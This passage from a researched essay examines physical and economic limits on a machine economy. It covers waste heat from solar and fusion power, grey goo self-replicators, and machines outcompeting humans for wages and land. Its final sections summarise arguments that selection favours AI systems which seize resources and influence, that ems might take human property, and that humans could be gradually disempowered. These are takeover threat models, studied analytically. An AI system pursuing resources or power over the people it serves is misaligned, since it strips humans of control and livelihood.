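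If a solar panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light replaces bright desert sand that reflects 35 per cent, then under 200 watts of sunlight per square metre the panel absorbs 180 watts where the sand absorbed 130. The extra 50 watts exceed the 40 watts of electricity the panel delivers. The air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway, so the true addition is perhaps 40 watts. Panels delivering a petawatt of electricity would therefore cause a forcing of about 2 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, about the same as a petawatt of heat from fusion.

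A forest reflects about 15 per cent of sunlight, so panels there would add only about a fifth as much heat, but clearing the trees would destroy habitat and release carbon. Open ocean is darker than a panel, so floating panels could cool the planet slightly, but they would cost more, have to survive storms, and shade the life below. Every location has at least one drawback in heat, habitat or cost.

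### A million watts for each person

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, estimated how much solar energy a mature machine economy could capture on Earth in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He started from the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of this would give at least 10^16 watts, or about a million watts per person, compared with about 2,400 watts per person today.

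A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on about 100. Shulman calculated that if computers and robots became as efficient as biology, a million watts per person could run either 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots. He valued the AI's work at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's wages for skilled work, though wages would be unlikely to stay the same with so many new workers.

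Today's machines are far less efficient. A leading AI chip, which Shulman thinks may match a brain's computing power, draws around 1,000 watts, and a typical industrial robot averages about the same. A million watts would therefore run about 1,000 of either.

Fusion could not safely supply this budget on Earth:

10^16 watts ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 20 watts per square metre

That is five times the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. It would be higher if the million watts were electricity, because power stations that boil water release two or three watts of heat for each watt they deliver.

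Shulman's energy budget relies on solar power, which avoids most of that heat but needs an enormous area. Generating 10^16 watts with Binder's film would take 250 million square kilometres, about half the planet's surface and far more than all its land. Even the best laboratory cells, at 39 per cent efficiency, would need slightly more than all the land. The budget is physically possible if panels cover much of the ocean, but the living world could not then remain anything like it is today.

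Producing one petawatt would take a sixth of the land, which is easier to imagine alongside farms and forests. It would still be 50 times as much energy as people use today. Each person's share would be about 120,000 watts, enough to run 1,200 robots as efficient as a human body or 120 that draw 1,000 watts each.

### How many robots could the Earth support?

Davidson and Hadshar used the same sunlight to estimate a carrying capacity for robots. In their note for Forethought, they assumed that 5 per cent of it would power humanoids using 100 watts each:

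10^16 watts ÷ 100 watts = 10^14 robots

That is 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 per person. By their count, manufacturers had built 100,000 humanoids by 2025, a billionth as many. They think energy rather than raw material would set the limit, because a capable machine can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements, as the human body does.

The figure is an upper bound on how many robots the available energy could run. There would be two robots for every three square metres of land, and solar panels would need the same space. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 6 trillion tonnes in total, more than 20 times the iron in all known resources. Steel robots would run out of iron before they ran out of energy, so the estimate depends on engineers learning to build with carbon, silicon and aluminium. It also leaves no power for the mines and factories that make the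 robots.

Waste heat equal to about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight is enough to warm the Earth by 3 degrees. Davidson and Hadshar therefore set the limit far too high when they warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun.

Carrying capacity therefore depends on how much change people will accept. If they allowed 0.3 degrees of warming from machines that didn't run on sunlight, the limit would be 200 terawatts. That could power 200 billion robots at 1,000 watts each, or 24 per person, if nothing else used energy.

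### A thousand years, or 67

The astrobiologists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam found that if a civilisation on a planet like Earth increased its energy use by about 1 per cent a year, the planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. For humanity, the growth started around 1800.

Their model balances the heat a planet receives against the heat it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. They considered two danger points. At 6 degrees of warming, ecological simulations suggest that extinctions could cascade through food webs worldwide. At about 42 degrees, water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere and the planet could gradually lose its oceans.

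In Balbi and Lingam's model, the 6-degree point corresponds to about 10,000 terawatts of non-solar power, the same as Shulman's budget, and the 42-degree point to nearly 90,000. At 1 per cent annual growth from today's level, humanity would reach the two points in about 630 and 840 years. With yearly doubling it would take 9 and 12 years, so humanity would cross the threshold for mass extinction only three years before the threshold for the eventual loss of the oceans. The model leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the lower atmosphere, so the dangerous temperatures could come sooner.

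Nachtrieb and Smith reach a much more alarming date of 67 years, using what they call the Kelvin limit, the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 degrees Celsius. Their formula is:

t = k ÷ r

Here r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of power at the limit to power today. They find that k is about 10, so energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold to reach the limit. At 15 per cent growth a year, that would take 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67 years.

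The calculation applies the 15 per cent, which is the recent growth rate of data centres, to 633 exajoules a year, which is all the energy that humanity uses. It therefore assumes that the energy use of cars, steelworks and home heating will grow as fast as that of data centres. *The Kelvin Limit* mistakes the starting figure for the demand of data centres alone, an easy mistake because only that reading fits the growth rate.

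If data centres alone grew at 15 per cent a year from their present 55 gigawatts, they would reach the boiling limit in about 106 years. The same blog post points out, though, that people would die long before the surface boiled. Data centres would reach a limit of 2,000 terawatts, which brings 3 degrees of warming, in about 70 years. This is close to the published 67 only because the two errors cancel out.

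The value of k also has a smaller error. A value of 10 requires the Earth to start at −18 degrees, its temperature as seen from space, rather than its average surface temperature of about 15 degrees. Starting from 15 degrees gives 62 years instead of 67.

Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's demand grows at 15 per cent a year and everything else at 2 per cent. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion uses up its main fuel, the deuterium in the oceans, by 2200. The simulation leaves out climate, but heat would limit this growth before the deuterium ran out. Using up the deuterium while growing at 15 per cent a year would bring the economy to about 7.5 × 10^22 watts, and a planet radiating that much would have a surface at about 7,000 degrees, hotter than the Sun's.

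### The claim of a threshold in 6.5 years

A second paper by the authors of the argument about solar heat gives the shortest deadline. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, say that without radical change, accumulating heat will cross a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years. They assume that the Earth is 0.3 degrees short of 1.5 degrees of warming, and that it takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules to warm the climate system by one degree:

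0.3 × 4.76 × 10^23 ≈ 1.42 × 10^23 joules

They then divide this by the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy it absorbs minus the energy it radiates. The imbalance is 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year across the whole planet, so the result is 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but the imbalance that Zhu and Zhu call "un-emitted waste heat" is nearly all heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, not heat released by machines. All of humanity's energy use produces about 6.3 × 10^20 joules of heat a year, less than 3 per cent of the imbalance. At that rate, it would take 225 years to cause the remaining 0.3 degrees of warming, even if none of the heat escaped into space. Heat from data centres alone would take about 80,000 years.

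| Source of heat | Joules per year | Time to add 1.42 × 10^23 joules |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's energy imbalance | 2.19 × 10^22 | 6.5 years |
| All human energy use | 6.3 × 10^20 | 225 years |
| All data centres | 1.7 × 10^18 | about 80,000 years |

Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is a minor factor for now. But they also describe a scenario in which waste heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 terawatts over that period, or 10 to 22 times all the power that humanity uses. Even a machine economy that started at humanity's current power use and doubled every year would average only about 100 terawatts over the next four years. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats both the 6.5-year figure and the description of the imbalance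 as waste heat.

The world may well cross 1.5 degrees around that date, given how little of the carbon budget is left. But the remedy is to cut greenhouse gases, and switching off every data centre would help mainly because less fuel would be burned to power them. Zhu and Zhu also propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary. The existing boundary for radiative forcing could cover it, since waste heat and greenhouse gases can both be measured in watts per square metre.

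Their figure for the Earth's heat capacity can also be used to estimate how much warning people would get. Suppose power use from non-solar sources doubles every year until it reaches 2,000 terawatts. By then the machines have released about 9 × 10^22 joules, enough to warm the Earth by only 0.2 degrees, because the oceans take a long time to heat up. If growth stopped there, nearly 3 more degrees would follow over decades and centuries. If people debated the temperature readings for two years while growth continued, power use would quadruple.

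This is the kind of delay that caused overshoot in the *Limits to Growth* model. Warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide, though. If the owners switched off three-quarters of the machines, the forcing from their heat would fall by three-quarters almost at once, while carbon dioxide from a coal-fired boom would go on warming the planet for centuries.

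## Could tiny self-copying machines consume living nature?

A machine economy would harm plants and animals as a side effect of mining, generating power and releasing heat. In the "grey goo" scenario, machines too small to see would consume them directly, breaking down living matter for its carbon and energy and building copies of themselves until little was left alive. No known law of physics forbids this, but physics limits how fast it could happen. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it is very unlikely that anyone would build one by accident.

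### Drexler's warning

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. He pointed out that early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts, and thought artificial organisms might beat natural ones for the same reason. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants. Tough "bacteria" that could digest anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The book gave grey goo only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but magazine coverage soon made it its best-known idea.

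Grey goo would need far less outside support than a robot species does. Even the atomically precise factories that might come at the end of an industrial explosion would depend on suppliers and power lines, whereas a free-living replicator would get both its raw material and its fuel from a leaf. Living matter would be a much richer source of both than rock. It is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with 0.03 per cent for the rock of the Earth's crust, and rock contains almost no usable energy. The plants on an average square metre of land hold at least as much energy as ten days of sunshine would deliver there.

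### Freitas's speed limits

Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's plan for a lunar factory, made the first detailed estimate of how fast grey goo could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, Freitas (2000) called the process ecophagy, the eating of an ecosystem. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited food and no trouble shedding heat, the descendants of one such machine could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

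Heat makes this impossible for any machine that engineers can foresee. Rearranging the chemical bonds in a kilogram of material would release about 100 megajoules, on an estimate that Freitas took from Drexler. Most of the heat would come at the end, because half of all the machines would be built in the final doubling. To find how long that doubling must take, Freitas chose a maximum temperature for the Earth and divided the heat by the extra power that the planet would radiate at that temperature:

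5 × 10^23 joules ÷ 10^16 watts = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months

This leads to his best-known result, that a conversion slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4 degrees would take about 20 months. The table lists his minimum times for the last doubling at other temperatures and for machines that waste less energy.

| Rise in the Earth's temperature | 100 megajoules per kilogram | 10 megajoules per kilogram | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
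|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 degrees | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92 degrees (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could come close to that. Living things are a reasonable guide to what chemistry can do, since evolution has been improving their efficiency for billions of years. Plants and algae use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

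Even on Freitas's own assumptions, 20 months is probably too long. The heat in his calculation is about five times what he says burning the whole living world would release. He seems to have counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although the finished machines would weigh only 23 per cent as much and half of them would exist before the last doubling began. But the earlier doublings would also have to slow down to stay below the temperature limit, which roughly doubles the corrected time. Together, these corrections give four or five months.

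The 4-degree figure is also rough, because the calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect. With that effect included, a steady 10^16 watts would eventually warm the Earth by 6 to 15 degrees, though the oceans would hardly have begun to warm within a few months. Most of the heat would appear where the plants are. Spread over the land alone, it would be about 67 watts per square metre, a third of what a sunny place gets from the Sun, and nobody could miss it. Climate scientists would probably notice a much smaller change than 4 degrees, which Freitas treated as roughly the smallest they would notice at once.

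Machines that copied themselves slowly enough to stay cool would instead have to destroy plants faster than they grew back. Freitas estimated that this would require them to destroy between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year.

Freitas also considered replicators that didn't eat living things. Machines that lived on rock and sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to equal the weight of all life, even if they covered every continent. The most worrying case was a floating dust that fed on carbon dioxide and ran on sunlight. In theory it could block out the Sun in two days, with only three and a half hours between the first dimming that instruments would detect and complete darkness. After that the machines would shade one another and their growth would stop accelerating. Such dust would have to consist almost entirely of the four elements that are common in air, which he thought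 would be very difficult, but if it could be made, heat would give no useful warning of it.

### Would a warning be enough?

Detecting the machines would help only if somebody could stop them. Freitas proposed using satellites to watch the Earth's surface for hot spots and preparing defensive machines, preferably ones that couldn't copy themselves. One version of this defence would need 10^21 microscopic machines to check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts.

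Readers on a futurist mailing list criticised this part of the paper within days. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate, then raised several objections. He said the 20-month scenario made no sense, because the goo was bound to be detected at some point and so might as well grow faster and let the temperature rise (quoted in Lorrey, 2000). He also objected that Freitas had matched very advanced defenders, able to inspect every cell on the planet, against very primitive attackers that used energy less efficiently than green plants. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed this point. Finney wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone could build such a defence. Peter McCluskey (2000) doubted Freitas's assumption that the heat would slow the machines down.

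Finney's point about the mismatch is the most damaging. A fast conversion would still be hot and therefore obvious, but it might still be impossible to stop. Freitas and Ralph Merkle later wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. They opposed a ban on molecular nanotechnology because they expected it to fail and to hold back mainly the responsible groups working on defence. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies, had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that a protective shield might itself malfunction and attack living things.

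Even Freitas called for a narrower ban, an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that could forage and reproduce on their own. His proposal allowed computer simulations of them.

### Why the fear faded

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that making useful things would not require free-living replicators. A small factory could build a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but each factory would stay in place and depend on purified chemicals and outside instructions. A machine that also had to find food, digest it and carry its own blueprint would be harder to design and worse at making anything else. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered public debate and distracted people from more serious issues, including competition between countries.

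British scientists were more dismissive. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop that year thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The full study, which the society published with the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. It focused instead on whether tiny particles in ordinary products might be toxic.

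The physicist Richard Jones explained in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) that rigid gears and arms work badly at the scale of molecules, where water behaves like thick syrup, surfaces stick together, and constant collisions shake every moving part. Living cells use soft molecules that take advantage of the shaking and stickiness, and evolution has had billions of years to improve them. Jones concluded that people should stop worrying about grey goo, because engineers would find it very hard to make anything better adapted to the Earth than life is.

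That is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that machines can't outperform living things. No leaf captures sunlight as well as an ordinary solar panel, which turns more than a fifth of it into electricity, while most crops store about 1 per cent. Engineers have beaten life at many single tasks like this, but a solar panel can't make another solar panel. Grey goo would have to do everything a bacterium does, including copy itself, and digest far more kinds of food.

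Jones thought this unrealistic for at least the next 20 years, and those years have passed without any such machine. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was won over by Drexler's book around 1990, wrote in his online notebook *Nanotechnology* in July 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but has turned out to be wet and chemical, more like biology than clockwork. Some enthusiasts disagree. In a forum post, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, Clark (2026) welcomed a new paper as an answer to the "sticky fingers" objection that atoms would cling to the tool meant to place them. Even if the paper solves that problem, placing atoms precisely in a laboratory is a very long way from building a machine that feeds itself and reproduces outdoors.

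The slow progress so far may be a poor guide to the next few decades, though. Drexler predicted in 1986 that automated engineering systems would speed up the development of his machines, and AI has only recently begun to do a large share of scientific research.

### What stops bacteria?

Bacteria prove that self-copying machines of this size are possible. The fastest double in 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh all other life on Earth in about a day and a half. This has never happened in more than three billion years, because bacteria run out of energy or some nutrient, or something kills them. Some of these limits would apply more fully than others to an engineered replicator.

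A self-copying machine would be limited by energy, whatever it was made of. Nutrients would limit it too, though perhaps not the same ones that limit living things. Across large parts of the ocean, algae have plenty of sunlight but stop growing because the water contains too little iron. The diamond-like machines that Drexler sketched would contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, while living things contain about 0.2 per cent. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long. A different design might avoid the shortage by using silicon or aluminium, which are common in rock but which most living things hardly use. But living matter would then no longer supply the building material, and a machine that got its energy from sunlight instead of living matter would grow much more slowly.

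Predators limit the numbers of many living things, but an engineered replicator might have none. By a common estimate, viruses kill about a fifth of the ocean's microbes every day, and other organisms eat many more. Viruses could not infect a machine without genes, and animals could not digest one made of diamond. New Zealand's rabbits also had few predators, but they still needed grass. Microbes might eventually evolve to attack the machines, as some have begun to break down plastic, but probably not within months.

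A biological version of this problem now worries scientists more than grey goo does. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. Many of the viruses, predators and immune defences that control ordinary bacteria might not recognise them. The scientists thought such organisms were at least a decade away and said nobody should make them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Mirror bacteria would face the same limits on energy and nutrients as other bacteria, so they would be unlikely to consume the whole biosphere, but they could still do terrible harm.

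The history of microbes also gives some reason for concern. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time. These ordinary replicators changed the whole planet, though it took them millions of years.

### Deliberate misuse

Phoenix and Drexler's argument is convincing about accidents. If useful factories can't feed themselves, a broken one just stops. Freitas likewise thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would emerge only from a long, purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments with artificial life. Drexler had also suggested in 1986 that replicators could carry and compare several copies of their instructions, which would make it very hard for a harmless design to mutate into a dangerous one.

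None of this would stop someone who wanted a weapon. Drexler warned in his original chapter that governments might use replicators as programmable germs. The astronomers Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) considered the question in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, a study of what a ruined civilisation would look like from another star. They accepted that grey goo is easy to avoid if engineers design wisely and armed forces show restraint, but included it because some civilisations might not be so prudent.

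Freitas's heat limit also gives much less protection against a weapon. It applies to machines that turn most of the living world into copies of themselves, but a weapon could do enormous damage with a far smaller mass of machines, which would produce far less heat. Freitas accepted that such attacks would be harder to stop. Advance preparation is the only advantage he attributed to defenders that would still apply in full once the machines had stopped multiplying and begun to destroy.

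The best protection at present is that nobody can make these machines, and a government that could would have little use for them, because they would destroy its own forests along with everyone else's. That might not deter a small group seeking as much destruction as possible, but the group would first need technology that the world's best laboratories are nowhere near having. Altering a dangerous germ that already exists is far easier than inventing a self-copying machine.

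## Could machines crowd humans out by competing for resources?

Machines could leave people short of food and shelter by outbidding them, without attacking anyone or eating living things. Most people live on wages, their own or a relative's, so the danger begins when machines can do people's work for less than people need to live on.

### When workers can be copied

Robin Hanson worked out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) how such machines would affect pay. In his model, computers at first take over only a few jobs. They make the remaining human work more valuable, as spreadsheets did for accountants, and wages rise along with output. This changes once a machine that can replace a worker costs no more than the worker's pay. Investors then keep adding machine workers until every worker, human or machine, earns only what a machine costs its owner:

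wage = P × (i + d)

P is the price of a machine worker, i is the interest rate, and d is the yearly rate at which P is falling. The owner has to recover the interest on the purchase and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. From then on, cheaper machines mean lower wages.

Suppose a machine worker costs $400,000, does as much in an hour as a person, and halves in price every two years, as Hanson assumed computers would. With interest at 5 per cent, the owner must earn about 40 per cent of the price each year to cover interest and the machine's loss of value, plus about $900 for electricity if it draws 1,000 watts. The machine works all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works 2,000.

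| Year | Price of machine | Yearly cost | Cost per hour | Most a person could earn in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $160,900 | $18.37 | $36,700 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $80,900 | $9.24 | $18,500 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $40,900 | $4.67 | $9,300 |
| 6 | $50,000 | $20,900 | $2.39 | $4,800 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $10,900 | $1.24 | $2,500 |

If one person's food and housing cost $12,000 a year, a full-time wage stops covering them after a little over three years. By year eight, a year of round-the-clock machine work costs less than $12,000.

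The price of machine thinking has recently fallen much faster than this. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million advanced AI agents at once, equal to about 1 to 5 per cent of the world's workforce. But these agents can't do every job, and robot bodies are getting cheaper much more slowly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which AI makes output 32 per cent higher by 2030. Even then, pay in office and professional work is only 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and other pay grows faster than it otherwise would.

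In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied his reasoning to "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. The owner of a skilled em can copy it, so ems multiply until most, like Malthus's labourers, earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware, energy and cooling, even though the economy is growing enormously. In the 2001 model, world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, but output per worker falls because the number of machine workers grows even faster.

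Hanson's model allows an exception. If the owners of capital will always pay for some services that only humans can provide, such as a meal served by a real waiter, wages rise with output. In his example, labour's share of output falls from 25 to 5 per cent, so pay at first drops to a fifth of its old level. But output doubles every 27 months, so pay recovers in between five and six years. Phil Trammell argues more generally in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that even if an economy could run without any human labour, human work might still become more valuable as machines multiply, provided that machines are not perfect substitutes for people. Labour's share of income would shrink while wages rose. In the main model of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), real wages fall and eventually recover, though this can take generations.

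### Bidding for land

Whether wages recover depends partly on whether production needs land or another resource in fixed supply. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that if factories and tools multiply as fast as machine workers, human pay can stay where it was. But if production also needs a fixed resource, human wages fall and the owners of that resource receive all the gains.

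Matthew Barnett used an equation of this kind in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025):

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is technology, L is all labour including machines, K is capital and W is land, which stays fixed. If c is 0.05 and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29 per cent in terms of goods generally, and a 41 per cent improvement in technology would make up for it. But the rent on land rises about 700-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change this, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same percentage. People would need ways to produce food and housing on far less land.

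Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He bases these odds on judgement rather than deriving them from the equation. He expects faster innovation to support wages for a while, until technology approaches its physical limits. In Malthus's world, deaths among the poor eventually made labour scarce and pushed wages back up. Barnett points out an important difference: if machines can do the work, the death of human workers doesn't make labour scarce, so wages can keep falling until they no longer cover a machine's electricity.

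Machines could outbid farmers for land without being very rich. A hectare of present-day solar farm produces about 100 kilowatts on average, enough for 100 machines that draw 1,000 watts each. At $44 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $38,500 a year, whereas a hectare of wheat brings in roughly $1,000. Most of the solar income has to pay for the panels, but if only 5 per cent were left for rent, the landowner would get nearly twice what the whole wheat crop sells for. Solar farms cover so little land today that they hardly affect the price of bread. They would affect it a great deal in a machine economy that ran on a petawatt from such farms, because they would need two-thirds of the world's land.

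Korinek and Stiglitz think people would benefit at first, because machines mostly need materials such as silicon that people have little direct use for. Later, people and machines would compete for land and energy. They expect the population to shrink as more and more people decide they can't afford enough space and education for children, rather than through mass starvation.

One proposal is to protect people with a kind of human "reservation". People own the land at the start, so a law could forbid them to sell it to machines. Many would be tempted to sell, because a machine could earn more from the land and would offer a high price. Energy is used up when people consume it, so the law would have to give each person a permanent right to a yearly supply. Governments could also tax land rents and share out the money. Such a tax does little harm to production, because it doesn't reduce the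 amount of land.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reply that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. They gain when each specialises in whatever it gives up the least to produce.

Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and can cook 100 meals or give ten haircuts in that time, while a person can cook one meal or give one haircut. Each haircut takes the place of ten meals if the machine gives it but only one if the person does, so the person has a comparative advantage in cutting hair. But no customer will pay him more than 10 cents a haircut, because a machine can do it for that. He earns $1 for a ten-hour day. If expensive land has pushed the cost of a day's food to $3, he can't buy enough to eat, despite his comparative advantage.

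Ricardo's principle guarantees only that trade leaves him no worse off than he would be without it. If he had a farm, he could turn down the 10 cents and grow potatoes. If he owns nothing, he can't feed himself without trade, so even $1 a day counts as a gain. Epoch AI is right that the principle is compatible with any wage, however low.

### Living on investments

People also receive income from property. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will destroy wages but still make most people much better off, because they will live on investments. The three run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this being true. But their prediction is supported by Hanson's model, in which income per person rises quickly if humans keep a constant share of the capital.

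Suppose world output grew tenfold, to $1,250 trillion a year, and all of it went to the owners of capital, who reinvested half. The other $625 trillion would average about $75,000 per person. But the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. If their property earned the same return as everyone else's, they would get about $3,000 each. A 10 per cent tax on the $625 trillion, shared equally, would give everyone another $7,500. Keeping everybody alive would cost the owners little, but they or their governments would have to choose to do it.

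Property also has to stay secure. Hanson compares humans in the age of ems to retirees, whom workers today don't rob, partly because doing so would endanger the laws that protect everyone's savings. Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, pointed out that ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance in a human year would be about 40 per cent. His figure assumes about a hundred generations, all equally likely to rebel, but an arrangement that had survived the first fifty might be quite stable. Still, people would have very little time to notice a change in the ems' attitude. They would also have less to fall back on than savers do now. Someone who loses a pension at 40 today can go back to work, but in the age of ems there might be nobody willing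 to pay for human work.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating companies that AIs run and people own, which would be one way to keep ownership in human hands. One objection is that this would speed up the transfer of economic control to AIs, but the paper argues that AIs will become more important to the economy anyway, and that a human owner has good reason to stop an AI from spending the company's money on its own aims.

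### What happened to working horses

Machines have already replaced one kind of worker, the horse, almost completely. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology made horses more useful. They pulled better carriages, and railways needed them to carry goods to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States reached about 26 million around 1915. Then lorries and tractors took over, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. Gregory Clark observed that British horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage was too low to pay for their feed. Horse feed had taken up about a quarter of American cropland, which farmers then turned to other uses.

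The comparison supports the argument about wages, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Horses didn't own land or the factories that made tractors. They couldn't vote, sue or strike, and their owners decided whether they bred. Humans would start out owning all the machines and making all the laws. People who have no property or political influence are a better comparison, and even they can organise. Horse numbers in the United States have recovered to around 7 million, but only because many people enjoy riding, and a similar dependence on others' tastes wouldn't be a reassuring basis for human survival.

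### Selection among machines

Competition could gradually change who controls the machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution needs only variation, a way for traits to pass to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can happen outside biology. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from those that did well, and some spread much further than others. The systems best at gaining resources and influence would therefore become more common, even if that was bad for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls such traits selfish, and one of its examples is an AI that helps people build cleverer but less well understood AIs.

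Binder's growth rates show how such selection could work without any malice. In his tables, a machine economy that reinvests everything grows at 0.59 a year, and one that also supports human consumption grows at 0.32. Suppose 99 per cent of the machines belong to the economy that supports people and 1 per cent to the one that reinvests everything. The economy that reinvests everything would overtake the other after 17 years. A tax on both would reduce its advantage, but only if a government had the power to collect it.

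The usual reply is that designers, unlike nature, choose what to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that obey people. Caplan thinks companies would copy only the most docile ems, so the ems would pose no serious threat. Developers also have more control than dog breeders, because software rarely changes by accident when someone copies it and a company can replace a million copies overnight.

This is a good answer for individual machines, but their designers have competitors too. A company that pays for careful human supervision may lose its customers to one that doesn't. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, finds that this can happen suddenly. If every firm in an industry is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can put the all-human firms out of business at once.

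### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from wages to the rest of society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. If machines could replace people in every role, people could lose their influence even if no AI seized power.

About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. If pay disappeared, most households would lose most of their influence over what businesses produce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or they might be unable to afford necessities because machines had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the second case, people without property would be poor, and would starve if nobody helped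 them.

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Governments that live on oil money rely less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. A government that taxed machines and used them as police would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens. But Norway has oil and is still a democracy, and several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. The Gulf monarchies suggest that people might live comfortably at the government's discretion. A government's independence from its people would lead to mass death only if it also decided to put their land to another use.

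The argument about culture is the most speculative. In the past, a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out with that community. If AIs wrote and passed on most stories and ideas, an ideology that harmed humans could spread without healthy human believers. It might lead people to hand over more power or to have fewer children.

These changes could reinforce one another. If wages vanished, governments could support people with taxes on machines, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They think it could end in extinction, because keeping humans alive and well takes a lot of resources. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that humans would probably not survive for long.

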